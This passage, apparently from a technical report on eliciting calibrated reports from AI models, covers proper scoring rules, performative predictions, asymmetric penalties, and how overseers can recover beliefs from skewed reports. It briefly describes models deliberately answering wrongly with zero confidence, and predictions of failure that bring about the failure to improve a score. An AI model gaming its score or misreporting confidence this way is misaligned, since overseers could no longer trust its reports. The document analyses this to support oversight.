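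A fixed penalty that favours high reports cannot account for all the results either. If the model's beliefs were calibrated, such a penalty would keep its average report above its success rate. But Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell to 17% late in the work, below its success rate of 27%.

Raters' preferences remain a possible cause, since none of these experiments varied them. One could train one copy of a model with raters who favour confident wording and another with raters who don't, then compare the copies' predictions. Statistical tests can also help distinguish a wrong belief from a penalty that treats errors unequally, given many reports with known outcomes.

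### When the prediction changes the result

Elicitation theory assumes that a report has no effect on the outcome. This is reasonable for a weather forecast, but a model that predicts its own success also does the task it is predicting. It may put in more or less effort, and its prediction may determine how much time or help it gets. For example, a model that has predicted failure could make the prediction come true by giving up early.

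*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what a forecaster should report when the prediction influences the outcome. The paper calls a prediction a *fixed point* if it is still accurate once the forecaster has made it. Suppose a model that predicts an 80% chance of success has an 80% chance of succeeding, and each further 10 points of predicted success raise the true chance by 2 points, perhaps because users give a confident agent more time. Predicting 80% is then a fixed point, with an expected Brier score of 0.160. Predicting 90% raises the true chance to only 82%, but gives a better expected score of 0.154. The inaccurate prediction has a lower penalty because it makes the outcome less uncertain.

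Let q be the report, f(q) the true probability given that report, and s the amount by which f rises for each unit increase in q. Setting the slope of the expected Brier score to zero gives

q − f(q) = s(q − ½).

The best report is therefore further from 50% than the true probability, as long as s is positive and below ½. If the fixed point in the example were 20%, the model would score best by predicting 10%, which would lower its true chance of success to 18%. A model that predicts it will probably fail can improve its score by making failure more likely. A model with full control of the outcome can get a perfect score by predicting certain failure and then failing, much like the models that deliberately gave wrong answers with a confidence of 0.

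For yes-or-no predictions, a designer who knows a limit on this influence can find a proper scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to the truth as desired. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a trained model may be inaccurate where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

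Changing the training method can work better. If each update treats the current outcome probabilities as constant and adjusts only the report, the reports settle at fixed points under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning that rewards a whole task does not isolate the report in this way, because it also reinforces the work that made the prediction come true. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can reward manipulating the outcome, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it.

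Sometimes no accurate prediction exists, because the prediction changes the outcome. Suppose an engineer helps whenever the model predicts less than a 50% chance of success, and the model succeeds 90% of the time with help and 30% without it. Any prediction below 50% makes the true chance 90%, and any other prediction makes it 30%.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that conditional predictions can solve this problem. The model could report a 90% chance with help and a 30% chance without it, which is accurate whatever the engineer decides. This works if the prediction affects the result only through the engineer's decision. Even then, an ordinary proper score may not reward honesty, because the model's answers influence which of the two predictions the engineer can test.

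### Cautious estimates of risk

Overseers may also ask models to estimate dangers, and a designer may want to penalise a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm. If the model reports an amount of harm under the nine-to-one pinball loss, its best report is the 0.9-quantile of its belief. For example, if its belief about the damage from a software failure is an exponential distribution with a mean of $10 million, its best report is about $23 million.

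When errors are weighted unequally, the best probability for a model to report can be higher or lower than the one it believes. Suppose a model believes there is a 2% chance of a serious attack, and a missed attack counts 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. Its best report is 29% under a weighted proper score but 0% under weighted absolute error. Under weighted absolute error, the best report is 0% for any belief below 4.8% and 100% for any belief above it. A penalty meant to make the model cautious can therefore make it report no risk.

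There are good reasons to want a cautious figure: missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm, and someone who has to act quickly may not have time to work out a safety margin. Models also tend to understate risk when they describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models' estimates of their own harmful behaviour were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general. Penalising understatement more heavily could offset this bias, though it would cancel it exactly only by coincidence.

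A cautious figure misleads readers who don't know that it includes a safety margin. A team that mistakes $23 million for the average may apply the same margin again and plan for $53 million, which the damage would exceed only once in 200 cases. Adding up cautious figures also overstates the total. For 100 independent failures of this kind, the reports add up to $2.3 billion, but the expected total damage is $1 billion, and there is a 90% chance that it will be below $1.13 billion. A higher figure in a later report could also reflect either stronger evidence of danger or just a change in the training penalty.

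If a report states which quantile a figure represents, readers can allow for the margin and check the figure against outcomes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, where they estimate how well a language model could score on a benchmark, given the computation used in its initial training. They wanted to know what the best models could achieve, but the highest scores were often outliers, so they fitted the 0.98-quantile with a smoothed pinball loss that penalises underestimates 49 times as heavily as overestimates. They estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations could score 54% on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems.

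Zhang and colleagues then checked whether about 98% of later models scored below limits fitted to earlier ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In hard mathematics, too many later models exceeded the fitted limit, which indicated that the actual limit had risen and the estimate needed updating.

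## Should unequal costs go into training, the prompt or the later decision?

A workshop that considers a missed brake failure 99 times as bad as a false alarm can weight failures by 99 in the training penalty and inspect every car for which the model reports more than 50%. It could instead state this preference in the prompt and let the model choose which cars to inspect. Or it could train the model with an ordinary proper score and inspect every car with a reported probability above 1%.

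The three methods can select different cars because real models learn from limited data and follow instructions unevenly. A perfectly trained model that followed instructions exactly would select the same cars with all three.

### How weights affect learning

Engineers often put costs into training because they expect the model to learn best what the penalty emphasises. Autor and colleagues call this the "aligned learning premise". They point out that a penalty affects both *choosing*, which is what the model reports given what it has learned, and *learning*, which is how well it can tell cases apart. A weight of 99 gives the right incentive for choosing, but it can weaken the incentive for learning.

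Suppose a model gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. If it learned to recognise a certain kind of shadow, that probability would move to either 30% or 70%, with equal chance. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, this would lower its expected penalty by 0.082. Now suppose errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much as errors on other cases. The best report is then 0.990 before the model learns about the shadow and either 0.977 or 0.996 afterwards. Because these reports are so similar, the expected penalty falls by only 0.003, with the two weights scaled to have the same total as in the ordinary score.

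More generally, with this scaling, the weights multiply the value of a little extra information at a belief p by

1.98/(1 + 98p).

This factor is 0.18 at a belief of 10% and 0.04 at 50%. It is above 1 only for beliefs below 1%, which is also the decision threshold. Increasing all the weights would not help, because engineers would normally compensate with smaller training steps.

The weighted penalty gives a network little incentive to learn coarse distinctions that don't affect the decision. Someone who inspects every car above 1%, for example, doesn't need to distinguish 30% from 70%. But the network may have to learn coarse distinctions before it can make fine ones. Autor and colleagues say weighting could conceivably provide the best incentives where initial learning is very easy.

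### Training without weights and adjusting afterwards

Autor and colleagues tested the premise by training a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or "no finding". They also trained an 86-million-parameter model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. In each test, one class had 99 times the weight of any other.

The researchers trained one version of each model with the weighted logarithmic score and another without weights. They then multiplied the second version's probability for the important class by 99 and rescaled its probabilities to add up to 1. They judged both versions by the weighted penalty and by a classification score that gives 99 times as much credit for correctly identifying the important class. The table shows averages over five training runs.

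| Class with the extra weight | Weighted penalty, trained with weights | Weighted penalty, adjusted afterwards | Reduction | Classification score, trained with weights | Classification score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
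| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower weighted penalty in every test, even though the weighted version had trained on that penalty. In every test except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. For pneumonia, the adjusted version was ahead after every pass through the training data, so its lead did not depend on when training stopped.

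Classification improved much less, because a better probability often leads to the same choice of class. It did not improve for cardiomegaly or infiltration and barely improved for cats. Training without weights therefore matters more to someone who uses the probabilities than to someone who needs only a yes or no.

The unweighted model needs the adjustment. Without the adjustment, it did worse on the weighted penalty in the pneumonia test than the model trained with weights.

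The experiments are better evidence for the method than for the explanation. About 0.3% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, or roughly 190 training images, and a weight of 99 gives these images almost a quarter of the total weight. In CIFAR-10, cats receive 92% of the weight. Relying so heavily on a few images uses the data inefficiently, which can by itself make a fitted model less accurate. Autor and colleagues doubt that this is the reason, because the unweighted model should then also do better without the adjustment. But the unadjusted probabilities are the best reports for a different penalty, so they could do badly on the weighted one even if the model had learned more.

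The researchers also kept the standard training settings, which other teams had developed without these weights, so tuning the settings for weighted training might narrow the gap. All the tests used image classifiers with many classes. Three of the four researchers had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found effects in the same direction that were statistically significant but small. They suspect that the problem grows with the number of classes.

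### Evidence in favour of cost-sensitive training

Earlier research gives less reason to avoid weights. According to Autor and colleagues, Charles Elkan conjectured in 2001 that it might make little difference whether costs enter during training or afterwards. Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded in 2022 that including the costs in the decision matters more than when they enter.

Some researchers design the training penalty around the later decision. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) observes that models in this field usually train on a penalty unrelated to the decision their predictions will support. It proposes penalties that reflect the structure of that decision.

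A penalty of this kind can help when a model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose four equally common types of car have brake failure probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 5% and 40%, and the model can only sort them into two groups. Under the ordinary logarithmic score, it does best by putting the 40% type in one group and the other three, which average 1.9%, in the other. Both groups are above the 1% threshold, so the workshop inspects every car.

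With a weight of 99 on failures, the best grouping puts the two safest types together, averaging 0.3%, and the two riskiest together, averaging 22.5%. The workshop can now leave half the cars uninspected. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed failure costs 99, the expected cost per car falls from 0.89 to 0.54. No later adjustment of the first model could achieve this, because that model does not separate the 5% type from the safer ones.

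Large networks can usually make finer distinctions than this, but they also have limited data and training time. Whether weighting helps therefore has to be tested for each task, by training with and without it and comparing the costs of the resulting errors on new cases.

### Stating the costs in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt. The prompt would give an abstention threshold t and the matching penalty for a mistake, as in Wu and colleagues' training prompts.

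If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer will score well when errors are penalised heavily and badly when they are penalised lightly, so no single model is best for every penalty unless it is always right. Stating the threshold lets one model be best throughout. Benchmark designers also don't have to agree on a realistic penalty, because even an arbitrary threshold is fair if it is stated. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, since a separate hallucination test would do little to change the incentives that the other benchmarks create. Auditors could then compare a model's accuracy and error rate across thresholds.

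In a 2026 *Nature* article, the same researchers tested a version of this rule that gave a model partial credit of t for declining instead of deducting points for a wrong answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) summarises the results for four leading models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined more questions as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

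On questions from the factual test SimpleQA, the models averaged between −0.05 and −0.31 points per question at a threshold of 0.75, and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 0.9. These scores are converted to the penalty scale, where declining every question earns 0. A negative score at 0.9 means that less than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right. The models may have overestimated their chances of being right or applied the threshold too loosely, but the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

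### Reply format and the stated threshold

Moon examined smaller models more closely. The main tests covered 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training. The tests used questions with short factual answers from the TriviaQA and PopQA datasets.

To follow a stated threshold, a model must be able to decline, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A high rate of declining is evidence only that the model can decline. Moon therefore varied the threshold separately from an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average percentage of questions that the 12 versions declined.

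| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the format instruction | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the format instruction | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the format instruction raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered that share by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires the share to rise with the threshold.

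Models that already decline 93% of questions can't decline many more, and their behaviour could be consistent if they gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. However, Moon also tested four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the format instruction, and raising the threshold increased these rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

Decisions on individual questions are stronger evidence. If a model's belief stays the same, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the format instruction, the 12 versions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one version was on 40%. Moon could not rule out that the stated threshold itself changes a model's belief.

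Other changes in wording also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, models declined 35% of questions under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They declined 55% when told only that they could say "I don't know", with no threshold.

Moon then supplied the probability, so that the models only had to compare two numbers. He gave them a proposed answer, its chance of being right and the scoring rule, and asked whether they would give the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule should give an answer that has an 80% chance of being right when the threshold is 0.5, and withhold it when the threshold is 0.9. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some of them gave their own estimate about as much weight as the one in the prompt, so this test does not fully isolate the comparison.

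Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on a smaller version of this test. But with the format instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of questions they declined by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could partly apply the rule when given a probability, but hardly applied it when deciding whether to answer questions themselves.

Training on prompts with thresholds has had mixed results. He et al. got a model to decline more often as the threshold rose. But when Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 and only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not been trained on.

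### Applying the threshold outside the model

The operator can also leave the costs out of the prompt and decide which answers to release. The ratio of the costs determines the threshold, which is 1% for the brakes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that the threshold can differ from case to case. If a missed failure in a school bus would be 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the workshop can inspect the bus when the probability of failure is above 0.1%, without retraining the model.

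A threshold calculated from the costs requires calibrated probabilities. The same paper describes an alternative called *thresholding*, which tries many thresholds on a separate set of cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This can work even if the model's numbers are too high or too low, as long as they rank the cases usefully. But a new cost ratio requires a new search, and if the event is rare, the chosen threshold may depend on a handful of cases.

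Moon instead recalibrated the model's probabilities. Each model first had to answer every question. In a separate conversation, Moon then showed the model its own answer, had it label the answer true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". This raw probability is often far too high, so Moon used questions with known answers to fit a non-decreasing function that converts each raw probability into the share of such answers that are right. The system releases an answer only if the converted probability is above the threshold.

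This guarantees that the system never releases more answers when the threshold rises, but not that it scores better. The table compares this approach with the format instruction on the same 500 questions, averaged over the 12 versions. The gain is the average score minus the score from declining every question, where a correct answer earns 1 and a declined one earns t. The last column shows the gain from releasing all the correct answers and no others.

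| Threshold | Format instruction: answered, accuracy | Gain | External threshold: answered, accuracy | Gain | Gain with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7%, 82% | 0.025 | 46%, 71% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9%, 84% | 0.008 | 17%, 82% | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8%, 81% | −0.005 | 4%, 89% | 0.001 | 0.047 |

At 0.5 the external threshold did better for all 12 versions. The advantage probably came from answering more questions, since Moon found no clear difference in accuracy when both methods answered the same number. At 0.75 the difference was too small to tell which was better. The external threshold achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain at 0.5 but only a tenth at 0.75, so the models' ability to recognise their own correct answers limits how much any threshold can gain.

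These results depend on calibration data from the same datasets as the test. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of questions and scored worse than it would have by declining every question. It also scored 0.071 below the format instruction. The same raw number evidently corresponded to fewer right answers on PopQA. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the conversion was too cautious, but it still beat the format instruction by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5.

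The system did worse without the conversion. At a threshold of 0.75, using the raw numbers scored 0.10 lower than declining every question. The conversion doesn't need a huge amount of data. In a test on OLMo 3 7B at the same threshold, 100 questions with known answers were too few to beat declining every question, 200 gave a small gain, and all 2,540 added only a little more.

### When each option is defensible

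Applying the costs to the later decision is the best default when a model can report a probability for a yes-or-no question. Two workshops with different costs can use the same report, and either can change its threshold at any time. To calibrate the reports, the operator needs enough cases with known outcomes that resemble the ones the model will face. Moon's transfer results are a reason to repeat the calibration whenever the questions change.

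A prompt is a reasonable choice for a user who cannot retrain the model or get a probability from it. The user should try several thresholds and check that the model declines more questions as the threshold rises, and that it doesn't answer any it declined at a lower threshold. A user who wants few wrong answers but doesn't need a precise threshold may do well enough with a format instruction. In Moon's tests at 0.75, the format instruction scored about as well as the external threshold and needed no calibration data.

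Putting the costs into training is easier to defend when they are fixed and known, and when no separate decision follows the model's output. For example, when an agent takes hundreds of small actions, there may be no chance to apply a threshold to each one. Training may also work better for some language models. Moon cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi, Wang and Li in which training a separate model for each penalty worked better than applying an external threshold when the penalty was high.

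A lopsided training penalty can also be appropriate when a model estimates a quantity. If a workshop needs the 0.9-quantile of a repair time and the model can report only one number, training it with the nine-to-one pinball loss is sensible. If the model can report several quantiles, each customer can choose the one that matches their own costs.

An organisation should apply the costs only once, whichever method it uses. Suppose one team trains the brake model with a weight of 99 on failures, and another team, unaware of this, inspects every car for which the model reports more than 1%. The weight and the threshold both account for the same cost ratio, so the workshop inspects every car with more than about a 1 in 9,800 chance of brake failure, although its costs justify inspection only above 1 in 100.

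## How can an overseer recover a belief from a skewed report?

If a team that inherits the brake model knows that the trainers gave failures a weight of 99, it can remove the effect of that weight from each report before applying its own 1% threshold. This avoids counting the seriousness of a missed failure twice. Recovering the belief is harder when the report is a number of hours, and harder still when nobody knows the penalty.

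### Undoing a known weight

A weight of w on one outcome of a strictly proper score multiplies the odds by w, so dividing the odds of a report t by w gives the belief:

p = t/(t + w(1 − t)).

For t = 0.84 and w = 99, p is 0.05. The formula is exact, but models usually state probabilities as whole percentages. The table shows which beliefs lead to the same rounded report when w = 99.

| Rounded report | Beliefs that produce it |
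|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98% to 1.02% |
| 84% | 4.9% to 5.2% |
| 95% | 15% to 18% |
| 98% | 28% to 40% |
| 99% | 40% to 67% |
| 100% | 67% to 100% |

The recovered belief is precise near the 1% threshold, so the workshop can still decide which cars to inspect. But an overseer can't tell whether a failure is merely likely or almost certain. Small errors in the report also matter more at the top of the scale. If the model writes 98% instead of 99%, the recovered belief falls from 50% to 33%.

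Asking for odds avoids the rounding, because a belief of 50% becomes 99 to 1 and a belief of 90% becomes 891 to 1. However, the weighted Brier score penalises a model very little for giving one of these reports in place of the other, so training may not have taught it to distinguish them.

The formula needs no outcome data, so it is attractive for rare accidents, but it assumes that the effective weight in training was 99. If the training algorithm's rescaling reduced that weight to 50, a report of 84% comes from a belief of 9.5%, not 5%. A change of task can cause a larger error. Suppose the trainers weighted only brake failures, and the model reports its actual belief of 5% for a steering failure. The formula would convert this to 0.05%, about a hundred times too low. The same error occurs if the model inflates its reports only when it expects them to be scored.

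### Recovering a mean from quantiles

Suppose a model trained with the nine-to-one pinball loss reports 23.0 hours for a fault search, and the workshop wants the mean to plan a year's staffing. The overseer knows that 23.0 is a 0.9-quantile, but many beliefs with different means share that quantile. The exponential belief with a mean of 10 hours does, and so does a belief spread evenly from 0 to 25.6 hours, which has a mean of 12.8. If the overseer knows only that search times are positive, the mean could be anything above 2.3 hours. It is close to 2.3 if almost 90% of the probability lies near zero and the rest at 23.0, and it has no upper limit because the longest searches could last any length of time.

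An overseer who assumes a shape for the belief needs fewer reports. If the belief is exponential, one quantile is enough, and dividing the 0.9-quantile by 2.30 gives the mean. If it is normal, two quantiles are enough. For example, a median of 16.6 hours and a 0.9-quantile of 23.0 hours imply a mean of 16.6 hours and a standard deviation of 5 hours.

With enough quantiles, the overseer doesn't have to assume a shape. Let Q(u) be the quantile at level u. If someone picks u at random between 0 and 1 and looks up Q(u), the results follow the original belief. The mean of the belief is therefore the average of Q(u) over all levels:

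mean = ∫₀¹ Q(u) du.

In practice, the overseer could ask for ten quantiles, at levels 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and average them. This gives exactly 12.8 hours for the evenly spread belief and 9.7 for the exponential one. The average is less accurate when the tail is long. Stretching the longest tenth of searches as before raises the true mean to 19 hours, but the ten quantiles average only 15.9. A hundred quantiles average 18.7, but the highest of them take many cases to learn.

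The model must also have learned to report quantiles at all these levels, for example by training with many penalty ratios and seeing the ratio in each prompt. If it trained only on the nine-to-one penalty, its answers to requests for the 0.3-quantile were never scored. Without any outcomes, the overseer can check that the reported quantiles never fall as the level rises. A 0.8-quantile above the 0.9-quantile shows that the answers don't describe a single distribution. With outcomes, the overseer can also check that about 30% of searches end before the reported 0.3-quantile. The overseer needs to repeat these checks for a new kind of fault.

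### Estimating an unknown penalty

An overseer who doesn't know the penalty, perhaps because the reward came from human ratings or the developer has not disclosed it, can estimate it from past outcomes. If 80% of repairs take less time than the model reported, its reports behave like 0.8-quantiles, so under the pinball loss the model acts as if underestimates are penalised four times as heavily as overestimates. The estimate is rough unless there are many outcomes. With 100 repairs, the 80% figure has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the penalty ratio could plausibly be from 2.6 to 7.3.

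Economists developed this approach for human forecasters. They had usually assumed squared error and then tested whether forecasts were rational. In *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) instead assumed that the forecasts were rational and estimated how lopsided the penalty must have been. They studied government budget deficit forecasts made by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the OECD. In the IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, the deficit turned out smaller than predicted in 15 or 17 of 20 years. If the penalty was a pinball loss, the forecasters acted as if underestimating a deficit was three to six times as bad as overestimating it.

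The overseer's conclusion depends on the type of penalty they assume. When the model reports 23.0 hours for the fault search, its average overestimate is 14.0 hours and its average underestimate is 1.0, counting errors in the other direction as zero. An overseer who assumes weighted squared error will conclude that the report is a 0.93-expectile and that training penalised squared underestimates fourteen times as heavily as squared overestimates. An overseer who assumes the pinball loss will conclude that it is a 0.9-quantile and that training penalised underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates. More searches of the same kind can't show which assumption is right.

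Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, give a similar example, in which one forecast is both a 0.40-quantile and a 0.35-expectile of the same normal beliefs. They argue that one cannot identify the penalty from forecasts and outcomes, since many penalties elicit the same statistic, so one should estimate the statistic instead. Knowing the statistic is enough for an overseer who only wants to know what a reported number means.

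An observer can tell which statistic a forecaster reports only if the possible statistics differ on the beliefs the forecaster holds. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, point out that squared error and absolute error lead to the same forecasts if every belief is symmetric. For yes-or-no forecasts, an observer can learn only the probability at which the forecaster switches from "no" to "yes". If a model recommends inspecting a car with a 1.2% chance of brake failure but not one with a 0.8% chance, it treats a missed failure as between 82 and 124 times as bad as a false alarm. To narrow this range, the observer needs cases with probabilities between 0.8% and 1.2%.

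Most of Lieli and Stinchcombe's analysis assumes that the observer already knows the forecaster's beliefs. An overseer who wants to recover those beliefs must first know the penalty, which cannot be inferred without knowing the beliefs.

Restricting the answers a model may give sometimes reveals more about the penalty. Suppose a model believes a repair has a 55% chance of taking 2 hours and a 45% chance of taking 10. Squared error and QLIKE both make the mean, 5.6 hours, the best report. If the model may answer only "2" or "10", squared error favours 2 and QLIKE favours 10. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, prove that such restrictions can distinguish between penalties that elicit the mean, but not between penalties that elicit the same quantile. They also revisited the budget forecasts and found that the estimated level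 gives no information about the shape of the penalty unless one already trusts the linear form.

The quantile level may also change from case to case. Schmidt and colleagues let it depend on the forecast and applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth from 1969 to 2012. The forecasts made at the end of each quarter fitted a constant level of 0.59, with a standard error of 0.04. For mid-quarter forecasts, the level rose with the predicted growth rate. A prediction of 2% growth was roughly a 0.55-quantile, and a prediction of 6% was a 0.71-quantile.

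Using expectiles, they found the same pattern in six years of daily rainfall forecasts for London from a European weather model. A forecast of 1 millimetre was about a 0.42-expectile and a forecast of 10 millimetres a 0.70-expectile. Experts tune parts of this model by hand, so the pattern could have arisen without anyone writing down a penalty that favours high forecasts of heavy rain. An overseer who assumed the same expectile level for every forecast would misread both the light and the heavy ones.

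### When a wrong belief looks like a lopsided penalty

All these estimates assume that the model makes the best use of its information. Suppose the correct belief about each repair's duration is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 hours. One model holds this belief and reports the 0.8-quantile, which is 4.2 hours above the mean. Another model's belief has the same shape but is 4.2 hours too high for every repair, and it reports the median. The two models give identical reports, so comparing reports with outcomes cannot distinguish them.

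Comparing jobs with different levels of uncertainty can help an overseer tell the two models apart. On jobs with a standard deviation of 1 hour, the model with the wrong belief estimates 4.2 standard deviations too high, and almost every repair finishes within its estimate. On jobs with a standard deviation of 20 hours, 58% do. For the model that reports 0.8-quantiles, 80% of repairs finish within its estimate on both kinds of job. But if the wrong belief is always too high by 0.84 standard deviations, the two models again give the same estimate for every job.

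Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, studied how often this ambiguity matters, using predictions of US output growth from 108 professional forecasters. On average, 90 of them predicted too little growth. Tests that assumed squared error rejected rationality for close to 30% of the forecasters. When the tests allowed different weights for squared errors in the two directions, the rate fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. The required asymmetry was modest, with most estimates between 0.3 and 0.5. An estimate of 0.4 means that overpredicting growth counts one and a half times as much as underpredicting it.

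The new test can still reject rationality because it uses other information available to the forecaster. If a single penalty explains the errors, the estimated level should not vary with that information. Suppose 80% of repairs finish within a model's estimates overall, but the figure is 95% for diesel engines and 65% for petrol engines. A single pinball loss cannot explain both of these figures. The model has probably failed to use what it knows about engine types, although a penalty that differed between engine types would produce the same pattern.

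With few outcomes, such a test often misses real mistakes. Elliott and colleagues required only 20 forecasts from each person and caution that passing the test is weak evidence of rationality. Allowing a more flexible penalty makes mistakes even harder to detect. For example, a level that rises with the forecast, as in the rainfall data, could also come from a forecaster who overreacts to unreliable signs of heavy rain. Patton and Timmermann developed tests that don't require a known penalty but do require assumptions about how the data arise.

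The forecasters' incentives provide further evidence. In a smaller survey that recorded employers, Elliott and colleagues tested the hypothesis that each forecaster was rational and faced equal penalties for errors in either direction. They rejected it for none of the six academics, one of 12 industry forecasters and six of 15 in banking. This fits the idea that commercial forecasters face more unequal penalties, although the sample of academics was small.

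### Correcting the payoffs

An overseer who controls the score and knows how the forecaster responds to it can change the score to prevent the skew. Offerman and Palley (2015), in *Lossed in translation*, tested this on people, who often dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

Offerman and Palley used a version of the Brier score in which reporting 50% always scores 0. Reporting 70% scores 0.64 if the event happens and −0.96 if it doesn't. For someone whose belief is 70%, that report scores 0.16 on average, so a person who cares only about the average should give it. But someone who feels losses 2.4 times as strongly as gains would prefer the certain 0. In the simplest version of their model, this person reports 50% for every belief between 29% and 71%, so no formula can recover the belief from that report.

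The remedy is to shrink the losses. Offerman and Palley asked 183 people for the probability that a random number would fall within a given range, so the researchers knew the right answers. They assigned each person to one of four versions of the score.

| Losses divided by | Average error (percentage points) | Reports of exactly 50% | Average shift towards 50% (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
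| 1 (no correction) | 12.9 | 39.8% | 12.0 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 23.5% | 5.7 |
| 3.7 | 7.9 | 10.1% | −1.0 |
| A value estimated for each person | 9.4 | 16.0% | 3.9 |

Only 5% of the correct answers were close to 50%. Using the value of 3.7, which came from earlier studies of people's attitudes to risk, removed almost all of the average shift. Estimating a value for each person did no better, perhaps because each estimate relied on a single choice between gambles.

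This correction would distort the reports of a model trained to maximise its average reward. Such training gives no extra weight to losses, so dividing them by 3.7 multiplies the reported odds of the likelier outcome by 3.7. A belief of 60% then leads to a report of 85%, and a belief just above 50% leads to 79%. The general idea still applies to models, but the correction has to match what the training algorithm does to the reward, for example by removing the division from group normalisation.

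Payoff correction can estimate the skew without outcomes from the task of interest, which helps when they are scarce. However, the forecaster must respond to the score on that task the same way as it did on earlier ones. The correction also has no direct effect on reports that the forecaster expects nobody to score.

### Recalibrating on known outcomes

An overseer with enough outcomes can correct the reports without knowing the penalty. A recalibration curve like the one Moon fitted replaces each reported probability with the frequency observed among cases given that probability. This corrects for the weight, incomplete training and any rescaling by the algorithm.

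The recalibration curve recovers the frequency of failure, which may differ from the model's belief. Suppose the model wrongly believes that certain cars have a 10% chance of failing, and the weight of 99 turns this into a report of 92%. If only 5% of those cars fail, recalibration replaces 92% with 5%. This gives the workshop a more accurate number than the model's belief. But an auditor can't tell from the curve whether the model is misinformed or its reward distorted an accurate belief.

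Estimating the curve takes a lot of data when the event is rare. To measure a 5% failure rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the overseer needs about 475 cars with similar reports. Measuring a 1% rate with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 2,500. If the overseer assumes that training multiplied the odds by a constant, they can use every car to estimate that constant, so they need fewer. The result will be wrong if the distortion has another form.

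An overseer can also recalibrate reports given in hours. Suppose they have 99 past repairs and want an estimate that is high enough 90% of the time. For each repair, they subtract the model's report from the actual time, then add the 90th smallest of these differences to the next report. If the next repair is like the earlier ones, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the amount added, whatever penalty the model trained on. This holds on average over all repairs, and checking it for each kind of repair requires multicalibration.

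Recovering a mean this way is less reliable, because a lopsided penalty shifts a report further when the model is more uncertain. For the two overhauls with expected times of 100 and 95 hours, the nine-to-one pinball loss led to reports of 106 and 121. If the two kinds are equally common, the reports are 16 hours too high on average. Subtracting 16 from each gives 90 and 105 hours, so the job with the shorter expected time still looks longer. The overseer has to correct each kind of job separately, or ask for a second quantile that indicates how uncertain the model is.

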